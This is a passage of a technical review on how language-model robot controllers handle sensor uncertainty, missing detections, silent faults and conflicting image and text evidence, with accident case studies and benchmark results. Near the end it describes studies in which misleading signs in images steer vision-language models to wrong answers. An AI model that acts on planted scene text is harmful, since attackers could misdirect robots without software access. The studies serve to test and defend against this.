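Designers who doubt that the error is Gaussian can use a bound that holds for any distribution. *Provably Safe Trajectory Generation for Manipulators Under Motion and Environmental Uncertainties* (2026) uses Cantelli's inequality, under which the chance of being more than k standard deviations below the mean is at most 1 / (1 + k²). The bound is 10% for three standard deviations and 50% for one, compared with probabilities of 0.1% and 16% for a Gaussian. The bounds hold if the mean and variance are right, but a robot that relied on them would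 often wait unnecessarily.

If there are recorded runs with known positions, it is better to measure how often the ellipse contains the target and enlarge it as needed. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does this for robots that track a moving target together, and the enlarged ellipses contained the target throughout more than 90% of missions. In the doorway robot's hall, a "95%" ellipse that contained people only 74% of the time would need to be 1.5 times as long and wide, which would raise the chance of intrusion from 16% to 25%.

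### Whether language models use stated position error

Conventional planners provide examples of sensible responses to uncertainty. *Chance-Constrained Sampling-Based MPC for Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2025) turns a limit on collision probability into an ellipse around each pedestrian that the robot's estimated position must stay outside. When the pedestrian's position is less certain, the robot reacts earlier and leaves more room, though its paths are longer.

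There appears to be no published test of whether a language-model controller does the same. One could test this by giving the controller the same scene with different covariances, error bars or intervals and measuring how much clearance it leaves.

Like SafePath and Thea, many systems give the model positions without stating their error. The driving prompt in *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats* (2025) gives past positions to the centimetre, such as (-41.30, -0.79). In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a language-model planner receives a map with each object's position and obstacle probability, but the map as described includes no position error.

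*A Pretrained Model for Bayesian Filtering in Heterogeneous Dynamical Systems* (2026) includes a filter based on a language model among its comparisons. For a tracking task, the prompt states the error as "Observation noise variance: 10. Observation noise standard deviation: 3.16228." Giving both numbers with their names is a good way to prevent confusion between variance and standard deviation, but we can't tell from the prompt alone whether the model uses either.

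The closest evidence on covariance matrices comes from *Language as a Sensor* (Naveen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which had GPT-5.2 write them. The model received a list of objects with coordinates, a sentence such as "There is a bag near the small table", and the identity of the table. It had to predict the bag's position and give a covariance matrix for the error in that prediction.

Each matrix's score measures the squared error relative to the stated covariance. A calibrated model would average 3, one for each dimension, and a higher average means overconfidence. GPT-5.2 averaged 72 on one set of indoor scenes and 172 on another. If every stated standard deviation were too small by the same factor, that factor would be 4.9 for the first set and 7.6 for the second. But the scores varied enormously between cases, so a minority of very bad predictions probably contributed much of the average.

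The researchers then added measured covariances for each spatial relation to the prompt as examples. The scores fell to 11 and 42, so the model seems to have made some use of the covariances, but it was still very overconfident. A small model they trained for the task scored 1.8 and 3.4. The wording of the prompt may also have affected GPT-5.2's answers, because it suggested a "sigma" of 0.05 to 0.2 metres for precise relations, although the entries of a covariance matrix are in square metres.

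Naveen and colleagues also combined these predictions with recorded camera data in simulation. In 44 runs in which the camera saw the target at some point, GPT-5.2's predictions raised the average probability at the true location from 0.6% to 13%. But the combination did worse than the camera alone on a logarithmic score, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. The trained model raised the probability to 22% and did much better on the logarithmic score. In three runs on a real Spot robot, the trained model gave the target's location more probability than a uniform guess would.

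Some evidence suggests that models respond to a stated range. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) tested how nine models estimate locations, lengths and distances from text and images. In one version, the prompt gave the range of ten earlier values, for example 0.1 to 0.3. The models' answers moved towards the stated range, and their errors generally grew when the prompt gave a deliberately biased range. However, the range described earlier cases rather than the error in the current measurement.

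In the same study, many models relied less on images when they were blurred. GPT-5 Mini estimated distances in a maze almost perfectly from text, but when it also had an image, it gave the image too much weight even though it read images less accurately. An accurate model can therefore still be poor at weighing sources by their reliability.

Other spatial tests don't settle the question because they measure something else. In *Benchmarking Spatiotemporal Reasoning in LLMs and Reasoning Models*, Quan, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models to locate an object on a 10-by-10 grid from four noisy distance readings. The typical error was 1.8 units for GPT-4o and 0.04 for o3, but the models only had to give their best single point. In *Do MLLMs Have Human-Like Spatial Commonsense?* (2026), models judged whether a black patch in an image was hiding another object. Giving them the patch's coordinates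 didn't consistently help, apparently because they calculated with the coordinates and relied less on the image.

Some robots use position error without putting it into text. *Loc3R-VLM* (2026) adds a trained output to a vision-language model to give a standard deviation with each position, and the standard deviation is higher when the position is wrong. *Toward Robust Multi-Layered Embodied Robotic Decision Making* (Mansour, 2026) describes a strawberry-picking robot that generates several possible shapes for a partly hidden fruit and uses a cautious estimate of success to choose a grasp. Ali and colleagues' navigation software plans directly with the uncertainty in its scene graph.

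### What a single probability hides

It makes sense for software to calculate the clearance probability unless there is evidence that controllers can use a covariance matrix. The main objection is that one number may leave out information the controller needs, especially if the task changes.

The objection is right if the chance of intrusion is given alone. In the invented example, a standard deviation of 0.3 metres across the path gives a 16% chance of intrusion. As the standard deviation grows, the chance rises to a peak of about 32% at 0.8 metres, then falls back to 16% at 2.85 metres because more of the possible positions are far from the path.

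These two situations call for different actions. With a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, moving the path 0.4 metres to the right reduces the chance to 1%. With 2.85 metres, the robot would have to move the path almost 6 metres for the same result, so it should look again instead. The chance is 16% in both situations, so that figure alone isn't enough for a controller to choose the right action.

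Satellite operators have the same problem. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (2025) explains that the calculated collision probability is small when the position error is large compared with the distance at which two objects are due to pass each other. The probability can therefore stay below the threshold for action even when the objects are about to collide. *Aerodynamic Collision Avoidance Manoeuvres in Very Low Earth Orbit* (2026) notes that the direction of the error, given by the tilt of the combined covariance, also affects how far a satellite must move to be safe.

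Standard collision warnings for satellites include the covariances and miss distance as well as the collision probability. According to *Early Prediction of Satellite Collision Probability Using a Hybrid TCN-Transformer Model* (2026), decisions to manoeuvre don't depend on the probability alone. But specialists and their software read those warnings, so the practice doesn't show that a language model would benefit from the covariances.

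A robot's message could keep the most useful parts in plain units: "Person 0.9 m left of the planned path. Standard deviation 0.3 m across the path, 0.5 m along it. Chance that the person is in the space the robot needs: 16%." The two standard deviations would show when the robot hardly knows where the person is.

For a new task, the controller could call a function that calculates the probability from the full matrix. Suppose a user asks the robot to stop one metre before it reaches the person. The error along the path now matters, and the 16% is irrelevant. One metre is two standard deviations of that error, so there is about a 2% chance that the person is at or before the stopping point. The function can return that number without the controller reading the matrix. However, the call takes time, and the controller has to detect that it needs a new number. Naming the path in the message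 should help by making clear that the 16% applies only to that path.

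## Missing detections, stale readings and silent faults

Stating the error in a person's position helps only if a sensor has detected the person. When the observation message mentions nobody, the controller has to judge what the omission means. A bare list of objects gives it no way to do so, because the doorway robot would receive the same list in all four of these situations:

| Situation | Chance that a person is in the doorway | Sensible next step |
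|---|---|---|
| Both sensors have just scanned the doorway and detected nobody | 0.3% | Drive |
| A trolley hides the doorway from both sensors | 10% | Move to where the sensors can see past it |
| Both sensors have failed | 10% | Stop, because a new viewpoint won't help |
| Both sensors scanned the doorway ten seconds ago and detected nobody | 6% | Scan again |

The 0.3% follows from the earlier example, in which a report of nobody has a likelihood ratio of 0.21 from the camera detector and 0.11 from the lidar detector. With the 10% prior, the odds are

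1/9 × 0.21 × 0.11 = 0.0026, a probability of about 0.3%.

If a trolley blocks the lidar's view, the lidar detector reports nobody whether or not someone is there. The probability of that report is 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If the camera reports a person at the same time, the probability that someone is there stays at 0.64. It would be 0.16 if the lidar had scanned the doorway and detected nobody.

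Suppose something blocks the lidar's view on 20% of passes, and the message leaves out whether the view was clear. The best possible estimate is then 0.35, which is right on average but too low whenever the view was blocked and too high whenever it was clear.

A blocked view can itself be evidence. If people often push trolleys through this doorway, a trolley blocking the lidar makes it more likely that a person is there. If trolleys block the view on 6% of passes with a person and 2% of passes without one, the likelihood ratio is 3, and the blocked view alone raises the probability of a person from 10% to 25%.

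Software can often use the raw measurements to tell these situations apart. If a lidar measures the distance to the wall behind the doorway, it must have had a clear view through the doorway. If the same beams return from one metre away, something is in front of the robot, and if no beams return at all, the sensor may have failed. The object list usually leaves out this information.

### Following a person who is out of sight

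When a tracker loses sight of a person, it can keep running the prediction step of the Kalman filter without the update step. The estimated position moves on at the last known speed, and its error grows. If the position had a standard deviation of 0.2 metres and the speed one of 0.3 metres per second, the standard deviation after t seconds is

√(0.2² + (0.3t)²) metres,

which is 0.63 metres after two seconds and 1.5 metres after five. People also turn and stop, so a realistic filter adds more error at each step.

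The person may also have left. If people come and go at steady rates, the probability that someone is in the doorway drifts back towards the 10% prior. In an invented example where this takes about ten seconds, the probability after t seconds is

p(t) = 0.10 + (p₀ − 0.10) × e^(−t/10),

where p₀ is the probability just after the last scan. If both detectors reported a person, it falls from 0.94 to 0.41 after ten seconds and to 0.14 after thirty. If both reported nobody, it rises from 0.3% to 6% after ten seconds. The old all-clear then carries more than 20 times the risk of a fresh one, although a list without times would show them identically.

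The tracker also needs information on whether the sensors could see the person's predicted position. If the camera has a clear view of that position and detects nobody, the probability drops from 0.94 to 0.77. If a trolley blocks the view, the missing detection is no reason to lower the probability. A tracker that deletes every object after a fixed number of missed frames, whether or not the view was blocked, may delete a person who has just walked behind the trolley.

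Thea's brief and the replanning system described earlier give the controller the age of a sighting. This helps a lot, but the controller still has to work out what the age implies. A cup seen a minute ago is probably still on the table, while a person seen a minute ago could be anywhere in the building. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) warns that an agent's perception errors can spread and accumulate over many steps. Writing an old sighting as a current fact can easily start such a chain of errors.

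### When a new label erases the history

A tracker can also lose its stored information about an object that its sensors still detect. This happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, before an automated Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The car used conventional software, with no language model. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car reported no sensor failures, and its radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

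The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal for its type. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was to continue along the lane. But when the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It treated an object of unknown type as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
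| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

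She was walking across the road the whole time, but the software kept discarding the positions that would have shown this. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its design didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says the software could predict such a person's path from their observed velocity only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

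The lost history was one of several failures. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The software also delayed braking for one second after it detected the emergency, to avoid reacting to false alarms. It wasn't designed to brake hard when doing so could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when the object is reclassified.

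A language-model controller could easily have the same problem. CuriousBot only matches objects with the same label, so a chair that the detector later labels a stool could enter its list as a new object. It is safer to match objects by position and movement, keep one identifier for each, and treat the label as uncertain. For the woman in Tempe, "Object 7, vehicle or bicycle, moving right across our lane" would have been far more useful than any single label in the table.

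### Whether models notice an omission

A controller might detect that something is missing without being told, for example when an earlier message listed a person and the new one doesn't. The evidence on this comes from text-only tests.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model overlooks a missing line or lists one that is still there. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on, averaged 71, and GPT-4o averaged 42. Three of the models were also tested on finding added lines and did much better, scoring at least 86.

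Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the attention mechanism, which a model uses to look up relevant parts of its input, because a deleted line leaves nothing to look up. When they put the words "missing line" in each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 67 to 83 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40 to 62. Part of the gain may come from telling the model where to look, but a robot's software can do that too.

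Few later scores are available, and the benchmark's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, lists only the original 14 models. A re-run in *Croissant Tasks* (2026) scored up to 98.6 on poems and 100 on number sequences, so comparing two plain lists may no longer be hard, at least for some models. The re-run scored only 23 or 45 on code changes, depending on which of two evaluation programs ran the test. In the higher-scoring code run, the answers listed an average of 13 missing lines per example, when fewer than four were missing.

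A robot rarely has a complete list to compare against, and the problem seems to be worse without one. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), three Qwen2.5 models reviewed answer keys with either two wrong items added or two correct items removed. The 7-billion-parameter model caught 71% of the wrong items and 10% of the omissions. The 72-billion-parameter model caught 86% and 38%, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions per correct key. A robot controlled by such a model would keep looking for things that don't exist.

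*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that a model judging a whole AI-written clinical note at once could overlook a missing fact, while a system that checked for each expected fact separately could identify it. A promising equivalent for a robot is to list every place that matters for the next action, with an entry for each even when there is nothing to report. The controller then reads "doorway: hidden by trolley" instead of having to notice that the doorway is missing.

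### Planning with objects that aren't there

Some models go further and make plans that use objects missing from the list. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models with tasks from two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. Each model read a task and a list of the objects in the scene, then wrote goals for a robot's planner, but no robot carried them out.

In one version, the researchers removed an object the task required. In VirtualHome, the models' goals still included 8% to 55% of the removed objects, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash was below 30%. When the researchers replaced the whole scene with an unrelated one, the range was 20% to 71%. The rates were lower in BEHAVIOR, where the instructions are closer to the goals the model has to write.

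The reasoning of two small models shows how this can happen. They were asked to wash clothes in a scene containing only a table, a cupboard and a plate. Both identified that the washing machine wasn't listed, but one inferred that "perhaps the washing machine is part of the scene", and the other that the task implied there was one.

Outputs that mentioned no absent object weren't always sensible either. Chakraborty and colleagues checked such outputs from five of the larger models. The models declined or returned an empty plan in only 3% to 20% of cases when one required object was missing, and in 17% to 74% when the scene was unrelated to the task. Otherwise they often used a substitute. One model turned on the shower because there was no washing machine, and another, told to pick up a cat, picked up some clothes.

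HEAL counts declining as the right answer because its object lists are complete. A real robot's list is seldom complete, so a washing machine that isn't listed may be in the next room. It is then reasonable for the robot to assume the machine exists and go looking for it, but not to start loading clothes. The prompts didn't distinguish "not in this home" from "not seen yet", so the models couldn't tell which was true. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

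Telling a model what is absent helped much more than a general warning. Llama 3 8B at first used 37% of the removed objects. It still used 31% after feedback that its answer was inconsistent with the scene, but only 5% after feedback that named the absent objects. With unrelated scenes, the general feedback reduced the figure from 66% to 59%, and naming the absent objects reduced it to 25%. So even naming the objects doesn't reliably stop a model from planning an impossible task.

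### Loud and silent faults

A failed sensor can produce an error message, or it can keep sending readings that look normal. A disconnected camera usually causes an error, but a camera stuck on an old frame may not. If that frame shows a clear doorway, the controller will go on reading that the doorway is clear even after something blocks it.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how software agents respond to both kinds of fault. The agents worked on 24 tasks, such as managing files, booking travel and controlling a vehicle, using simulated tools. Kraishan tested three pairs of models, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary one from the same family: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek R1 and V3, and two versions of Qwen3. In each of 1,920 trials, Kraishan either left the tools alone or introduced one of four faults into a single call. Three of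 the faults produced an error message. The fourth returned a plausible wrong value, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

A separate model, which wasn't told whether there had been a fault, then read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

| What the tool returned | Trials analysed | Agent treated it as a problem |
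|---|---|---|
| A correct value | 306 | 26.8% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| A timeout error | 379 | 91.6% |
| An error for an unavailable tool | 273 | 91.2% |
| An error for a renamed parameter | 284 | 91.2% |

Agents complained in 91.3% of cases across the three kinds of explicit error, 58.8% of cases with wrong values, and 26.8% of cases with correct values. If they would have complained in 26.8% of cases anyway, the wrong value made the difference in only about 44% of the rest, compared with 88% for explicit errors. These rates depend on what the agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault without mentioning it counts as having missed it.

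The reasoning models recovered from faults about as often as their ordinary counterparts. They treated faults as problems 9 percentage points less often, though they changed their next action 10 points more often. Three pairs of models are too few to establish a rule, and most of the 9-point difference came from Qwen. But in HEAL, Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse with thinking on, using 51% of the removed objects, compared with 39% with it off.

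In Kraishan's tests, wrong values seemed to do little damage to the tasks. The agents reached the same final state as in a fault-free run 60% of the time, almost as often as two fault-free runs matched each other (63%). The fault changed only the value the agent read, so if the agent didn't act on that value, the only harm was a wrong report. But a robot uses its readings to decide where to drive, so the same fault could cause a collision.

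### Whether a warning in the prompt helps

Kraishan also tested an instruction telling the two Claude models to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. When values were wrong, the agents noticed a problem 59.6% of the time with the instruction and 60.6% without it.

An earlier study, *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), seemed more encouraging. It gave five models arithmetic problems along with the output of a broken calculator. GPT-3.5 solved up to 85% of the problems without a calculator but only 23% with the broken one, because it tended to copy the wrong answer. The researchers then added a short disclaimer that the tool can make mistakes and that the model should verify its output. With step-by-step reasoning, the disclaimer raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81%, but GPT-4's only from 86% to 89%.

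Kraishan suggests that the setting explains the difference. Sun and colleagues' models judged a single output on request, while the agents had to notice a fault during a longer task. The setting may be part of the reason, but a second experiment by Sun and colleagues points to another explanation.

In that experiment, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro looked at images from a simulated household robot and decided whether to accept the output of its object detector or action planner. They too judged single outputs on request, but the disclaimer hardly helped. For the object detector, it changed the F1 score by at most one point. For the action planner, it raised Gemini's score from 49 to 55 when the model answered directly, but otherwise made no difference or lowered the score slightly.

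A disclaimer may therefore help mainly when the model has been deferring to the tool on questions it could answer itself, as GPT-3.5 could with the arithmetic. A warning that the detector might be wrong is of little help to a model that can't see clearly whether the object on the counter is an apple or a tomato.

The household test also included a version with the detector's raw confidence scores, which is close to what some robots put in their observation messages. Adding them lowered F1 by one to four points. The model had to apply the rule that the robot ignores detections below 60, for example to a countertop scored 63 and a dining table scored 47. The version without scores already listed which detections the robot would keep. This is a good argument for letting software apply the threshold, but only a weak argument against confidence scores in general.

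A list of the planner's common failures, such as trying to grasp an object from too far away, worked better than the disclaimer and raised Gemini's score from 49 to 63. Knowing how a component fails seems more useful than being generally suspicious of it. For a robot, this could be a note that the lidar often misses glass doors.

### Turning silent faults into loud ones

Kraishan's agents used software tools, so the exact rates won't apply to robots. The difference between explicit errors and plausible wrong values probably will, since a robot's controller also receives its sensor reports as text from other software. The controller's task is harder in some ways, because a false "doorway clear" report doesn't contradict anything when the doorway is usually clear, whereas an agent that books flights can notice that a price conflicts with an earlier message.

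Software should therefore look for silent faults and report them as explicit errors. It can check that camera frames change while the wheels turn, that timestamps advance, and that the lidar's distances to the walls still match the map. If a check fails, the message to the model should include something like "Lidar: no valid data for 2.3 seconds" instead of an empty list of detections.

These warnings can also be false. In the household test, the models rejected many detector outputs that had no mistakes, and a controller that receives frequent false warnings may stop when it could safely continue. Even when a model notices a fault, it may not handle it well. When a tool became unavailable, Kraishan's agents almost always treated the error as a problem, yet they reached the usual final state only 40% of the time. A robot that has lost its lidar needs a safe fallback, such as slowing down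 or stopping, that doesn't depend on the model finding a new plan.

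## Sensors that disagree, by fault or by attack

A second sensor can expose a silent fault such as a frozen camera image, but only if software compares the two sensors' readings before merging them. Comparing two distances takes one line of arithmetic, but comparing a sentence with an image is much harder, and a language model usually has to weigh them by itself.

### Testing whether two readings are compatible

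In the earlier example, lidar places a box at 4.0 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the camera places it at 6.0 metres with a standard deviation of 0.4. If both sensors work and their errors are independent, the difference between them should average zero, and its variance should be the sum of the two variances. Engineers divide the squared difference by this variance:

(6.0 − 4.0)² / (0.4² + 0.1²) = 4 / 0.17 = 23.5

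For working sensors with Gaussian errors, the ratio stays below 3.84 in 95% of comparisons and reaches 23.5 or more about once in 800,000. The fused result from earlier, 4.12 metres with a standard deviation of 0.097, does not show this conflict.

A Kalman filter can run the same test on each new measurement, using the difference between the measurement and the prediction:

(z − h(x′))ᵀ (H P′ Hᵀ + R)⁻¹ (z − h(x′))

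The 95% limit rises to 5.99 for measurements in two dimensions and 7.81 in three.

With a 95% limit, working sensors fail one comparison in 20. A robot that compares them ten times a second would get a false alarm every two seconds on average. Raising the limit to 10.8 reduces this to one every 100 seconds but makes small faults harder to detect.

Adding up several ratios makes a constant error easier to detect. Suppose the camera always reads 0.6 metres too far. A single comparison exceeds 3.84 only 31% of the time, but the sum of ten ratios averages 31, well above its 95% limit of 18.3. This works only if the random errors are independent from one comparison to the next, which may not be true of consecutive camera frames.

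The test also depends on the stated standard deviations. If the software gave the camera a standard deviation of 1.1 metres, the ratio would be 3.3 and the two-metre gap would pass. Two sensors with the same error will also pass, because their readings agree.

A failed test doesn't identify the faulty sensor. If radar measures 4.1 metres with a standard deviation of 0.2, its ratio is 0.2 with the lidar and 18 with the camera, so the camera is probably the faulty one. But all three sensors may be working, because the camera could be measuring the distance to the wall behind the box.

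### Disagreement between yes-or-no reports

The doorway robot's detectors give yes-or-no reports, so there is no distance to compare. When the camera reported a person and the lidar detector reported nobody despite a clear view, the earlier calculation gave a 16.5% chance of a person.

This disagreement is fairly ordinary. With the detection rates in the example, the camera alone reports a person on about 5% of passes and the lidar detector alone does on about 10%, so the two disagree on about 15% of passes even when both work as specified.

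One disagreement is weak evidence of a fault, but it can still matter. Suppose the lidar detector has silently failed on 5% of passes and always reports nobody when it has failed. After this disagreement, the chance that it has failed rises to 12%, and the chance of a person is 22% instead of 16.5%. Software can also count disagreements across passes. If passes are independent, eight or more disagreements in 20 passes would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

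### Two sensors on the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the sea off West Java, killing everyone on board. The plane had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose to measure its angle to the oncoming air. Mechanics had replaced the left sensor the day before. The new one was wrong by 21 degrees, and the installation test didn't reveal this, according to the Indonesian news site Medcom.id.

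A flight-control function called MCAS could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS used only one of the two sensors at a time, so a false reading from that sensor was enough to activate it. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, lists this reliance on a single sensor among nine contributing factors in its official *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* summarises the nine factors. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), lists the reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue in the conclusion of its review.

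On the previous flight, the bad sensor had caused warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. On the flight that crashed, the stall warning shook the captain's controls but not the copilot's, as Fortune (2018) reported. The crew would have had to work out the cause of the fault from these effects.

In March 2019, Boeing proposed that MCAS not activate if the sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps retracted, according to the aviation blog Satcom Guru (2019). The Lion Air sensors differed by almost four times that much. The redesigned software turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight if the difference exceeds a calculated threshold, according to a document from the US Senate Commerce Committee. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* adds that the regulator required an alert for pilots when the two sensors disagree.

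When two sensors disagree, the software can't tell which one is wrong, so it disables the function that relies on them. This works well if the vehicle can operate safely without that function. A robot that needs the distance reading to avoid a collision may have to stop instead.

### What to put in the message

The best form for the message depends on the result of the comparison.

| Result | What to give the controller | Example |
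|---|---|---|
| Distances are compatible | Fused value and its error | "Box 4.0 m ahead, standard deviation 0.1 m" |
| Yes-or-no reports disagree, but no more often than usual | Fused probability, with the reports it includes | "Person in doorway: 16%. Already includes camera: person; lidar, clear view: no person" |
| Distances are incompatible | Both readings and a warning, with no fused value | "Lidar 4.0 m, camera 6.0 m. Conflict: they normally differ by less than 0.8 m" |

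Listing compatible readings separately gives the controller more text to process and a chance to combine them badly. But fusing incompatible readings produces a misleading value. If the box is really at 6.0 metres, the fused value of 4.12 metres is wrong by almost 1.9 metres, about 19 times its stated standard deviation.

The doorway case is less clear. The 16% already allows for the disagreement, so a controller that only compares that figure with a limit doesn't need the two reports. The reports are useful if the controller can look again or has other relevant information, such as that the lidar often misses glass doors. The words "already includes" should make the model less likely to count the reports twice, although nobody appears to have tested this wording.

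Software can also choose the safer reading for a particular action. The robot should assume the box is at 4.0 metres when trying to avoid hitting it, but needs to resolve the conflict before grasping it.

### When the image contradicts the text

Some systems, such as Thea, give the controller both a written scene description and current camera images. If these conflict, software can't subtract one from the other, so the model has to decide which to follow. The studies below are question-answering tests without a robot.

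In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) gave four small open models 2,765 questions, each with an image and a passage that supported different answers. The passage might, for example, describe a grey sky while the image showed a blue one. They blurred the images and replaced words in the passages at random, then measured the probability each model assigned to each answer.

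The models' preferences moved towards the less degraded source, sometimes after only a small change. With scanned documents, mild blur moved Qwen3.5-4B's preference from the image to the text, presumably because the model could no longer read the small print.

Barua and colleagues could predict most of this behaviour with an equation similar to Bayes' rule:

log odds of the text's answer = prior + a × text evidence + b × image evidence

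They measured the prior by asking the model the question without either source, and measured each source's evidence by how far that source alone moved the answer. Bayes' rule would set the weights a and b to 1 if the sources were independent. They instead fitted the weights on cases in which at most one source was degraded, then predicted the results when both were. The table shows the percentage of variance (R²) explained by the fitted rule and two simpler ones.

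| Model | Follow the more confident source | Both weights equal to 1 | Two fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 61% | 72% | 85% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 45% | 48% | 80% |
| Gemma3-4B | 47% | 50% | 69% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 59% | 63% | 86% |

The models therefore seem to blend the two sources, but with the wrong weights. The fitted weights worked almost as well when the researchers covered parts of the image and made the passages less relevant.

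A model can follow the text even if it gives images more weight. On undamaged inputs, the text supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image, probably because the text stated the answer outright. Suppose "doorway clear" supplies 4 units of evidence and an image of a person supplies 2 units against it. If the model weights text at 0.6 and images at 1, the total is 2.4 − 2 = 0.4, so it gives "clear" a probability of 60%. In the same way, a flat statement in an observation message could easily outweigh a camera image.

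The balance between text and images also depends on the task. *Which Source Wins?* (Ghosh, Gupta and Wang, 2026) gave six open models either two different arithmetic problems, one as text and one as an image of text, or a chart and a report with conflicting figures. On arithmetic, damaging the text changed the preferences of five models more than damaging the image did. On charts, damaging the image had the larger effect on all six. GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash showed the same pattern on charts, and Luna also showed the same pattern on arithmetic. A designer therefore can't measure a model's reliance on images on one task and assume it will be the same on another.

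Both studies made a source harder to read. They didn't tell the model in words how reliable the source was, as an observation message might with "camera detects 40% of people in fog". A model may respond differently to such a sentence than to visible blur. A faulty sensor can also produce a sharp image, in which case the sentence would be the only clue.

### The order of the evidence

A model can give a different answer when the same evidence is presented in a different order. In *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three vision models an image and three speech models a recording, each with a written description that contradicted it. The instruction to answer from the image or recording always came first, and only the order of the two sources changed.

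In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, placing the image or recording after the text made the model follow it 10 to 28 percentage points more often. On one set of everyday photographs, Idefics3 gave the answer that matched the image 67% of the time when the image came first and 95% when it came last. Telling the vision models to prioritise the image in a conflict left the effect at 89% to 145% of its original size.

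Earlier research had found the opposite order effect. Li and colleagues reproduced it with Qwen2.5-VL, but the task instructions in that set-up moved along with the text. With the instructions kept in place, the model once again followed the image more often when it came last. A robot designer who rearranges a prompt could similarly mistake the effect of moving an instruction for the effect of moving a camera image.

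Putting the image last won't help every model. In *Tri-PvP*, Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models an image, a sound and a text that each supported a different answer. Qwen2.5-Omni generally favoured whichever source came last, but Gemma 4 sometimes favoured the first. When the image contained a written statement and the sound was a spoken statement, Gemma 4 followed the image in 76% of cases when the image came first and 46% when it came last.

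Li and colleagues suggest swapping the order of the sources and asking again. If the answer changes, the system can flag the conflict or ask for clarification before a risky action. This needs a second model call, so it suits a slow planner best. An unchanged answer doesn't prove the model right, since the model may follow the same bad source in both orders.

### Whether models point out the conflict

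A model that notices a conflict could ask for another look instead of choosing a source. Piao and colleagues' questions didn't mention that the sources might disagree, and the five models seldom brought it up. The models were most likely to point out the conflict, or list all three answers without choosing one, when all three sources were written or spoken statements. Even then, four of the models did so in only 1.5% to 14% of cases, while Qwen2.5-Omni did so in 60%.

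Models may have information that their inputs conflict without using it. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, showed four models images with false captions and asked what was in either the image or the caption. The models often reported what was in the other one. But on the dataset for which the paper gives detailed results, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the models' internal activity whether the image and caption matched.

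Piao and colleagues also tried changing how Gemma 4 chose its words, giving less weight to its usual answer and more to the answer it would give from sound alone. With written and spoken statements, the share of responses that avoided choosing a source rose from 7% to 39%. But the model also followed the text slightly more often, and the method needs extra computation. It is simpler for software to check for conflicts where it can and put the result in the message.

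### Text in the scene that misleads the model

Cameras also capture signs, labels and notes, and a vision-language model may treat the words on them as facts or instructions. An attacker can exploit this without access to the robot's software. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites earlier work in which misleading text in images lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 models.

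For *SIGNPOST-BENCH*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) edited the signs in photographs of 5,111 scenes and asked 20 models where each photograph was taken. Signs that pointed to the wrong place raised the median error from 282 to 1,347 kilometres. When the researchers could identify the false location, between 6.5% and 20% of each model's answers were within 50 kilometres of it.

Ignoring all signs would also make the models less accurate. On a 100-point scale of location accuracy, they averaged 47 with the original signs, 38 with the signs removed and 30 with misleading signs. Likewise, a delivery robot that finds rooms by their door numbers needs to read some of the text around it.

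Two models received a warning about conflicting text. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified 49% of the conflicts with the warning and 14% without it, while GPT-4o mini's rate fell from 33% to 19% with the warning. Neither model improved at both identifying conflicts and locating the scene.

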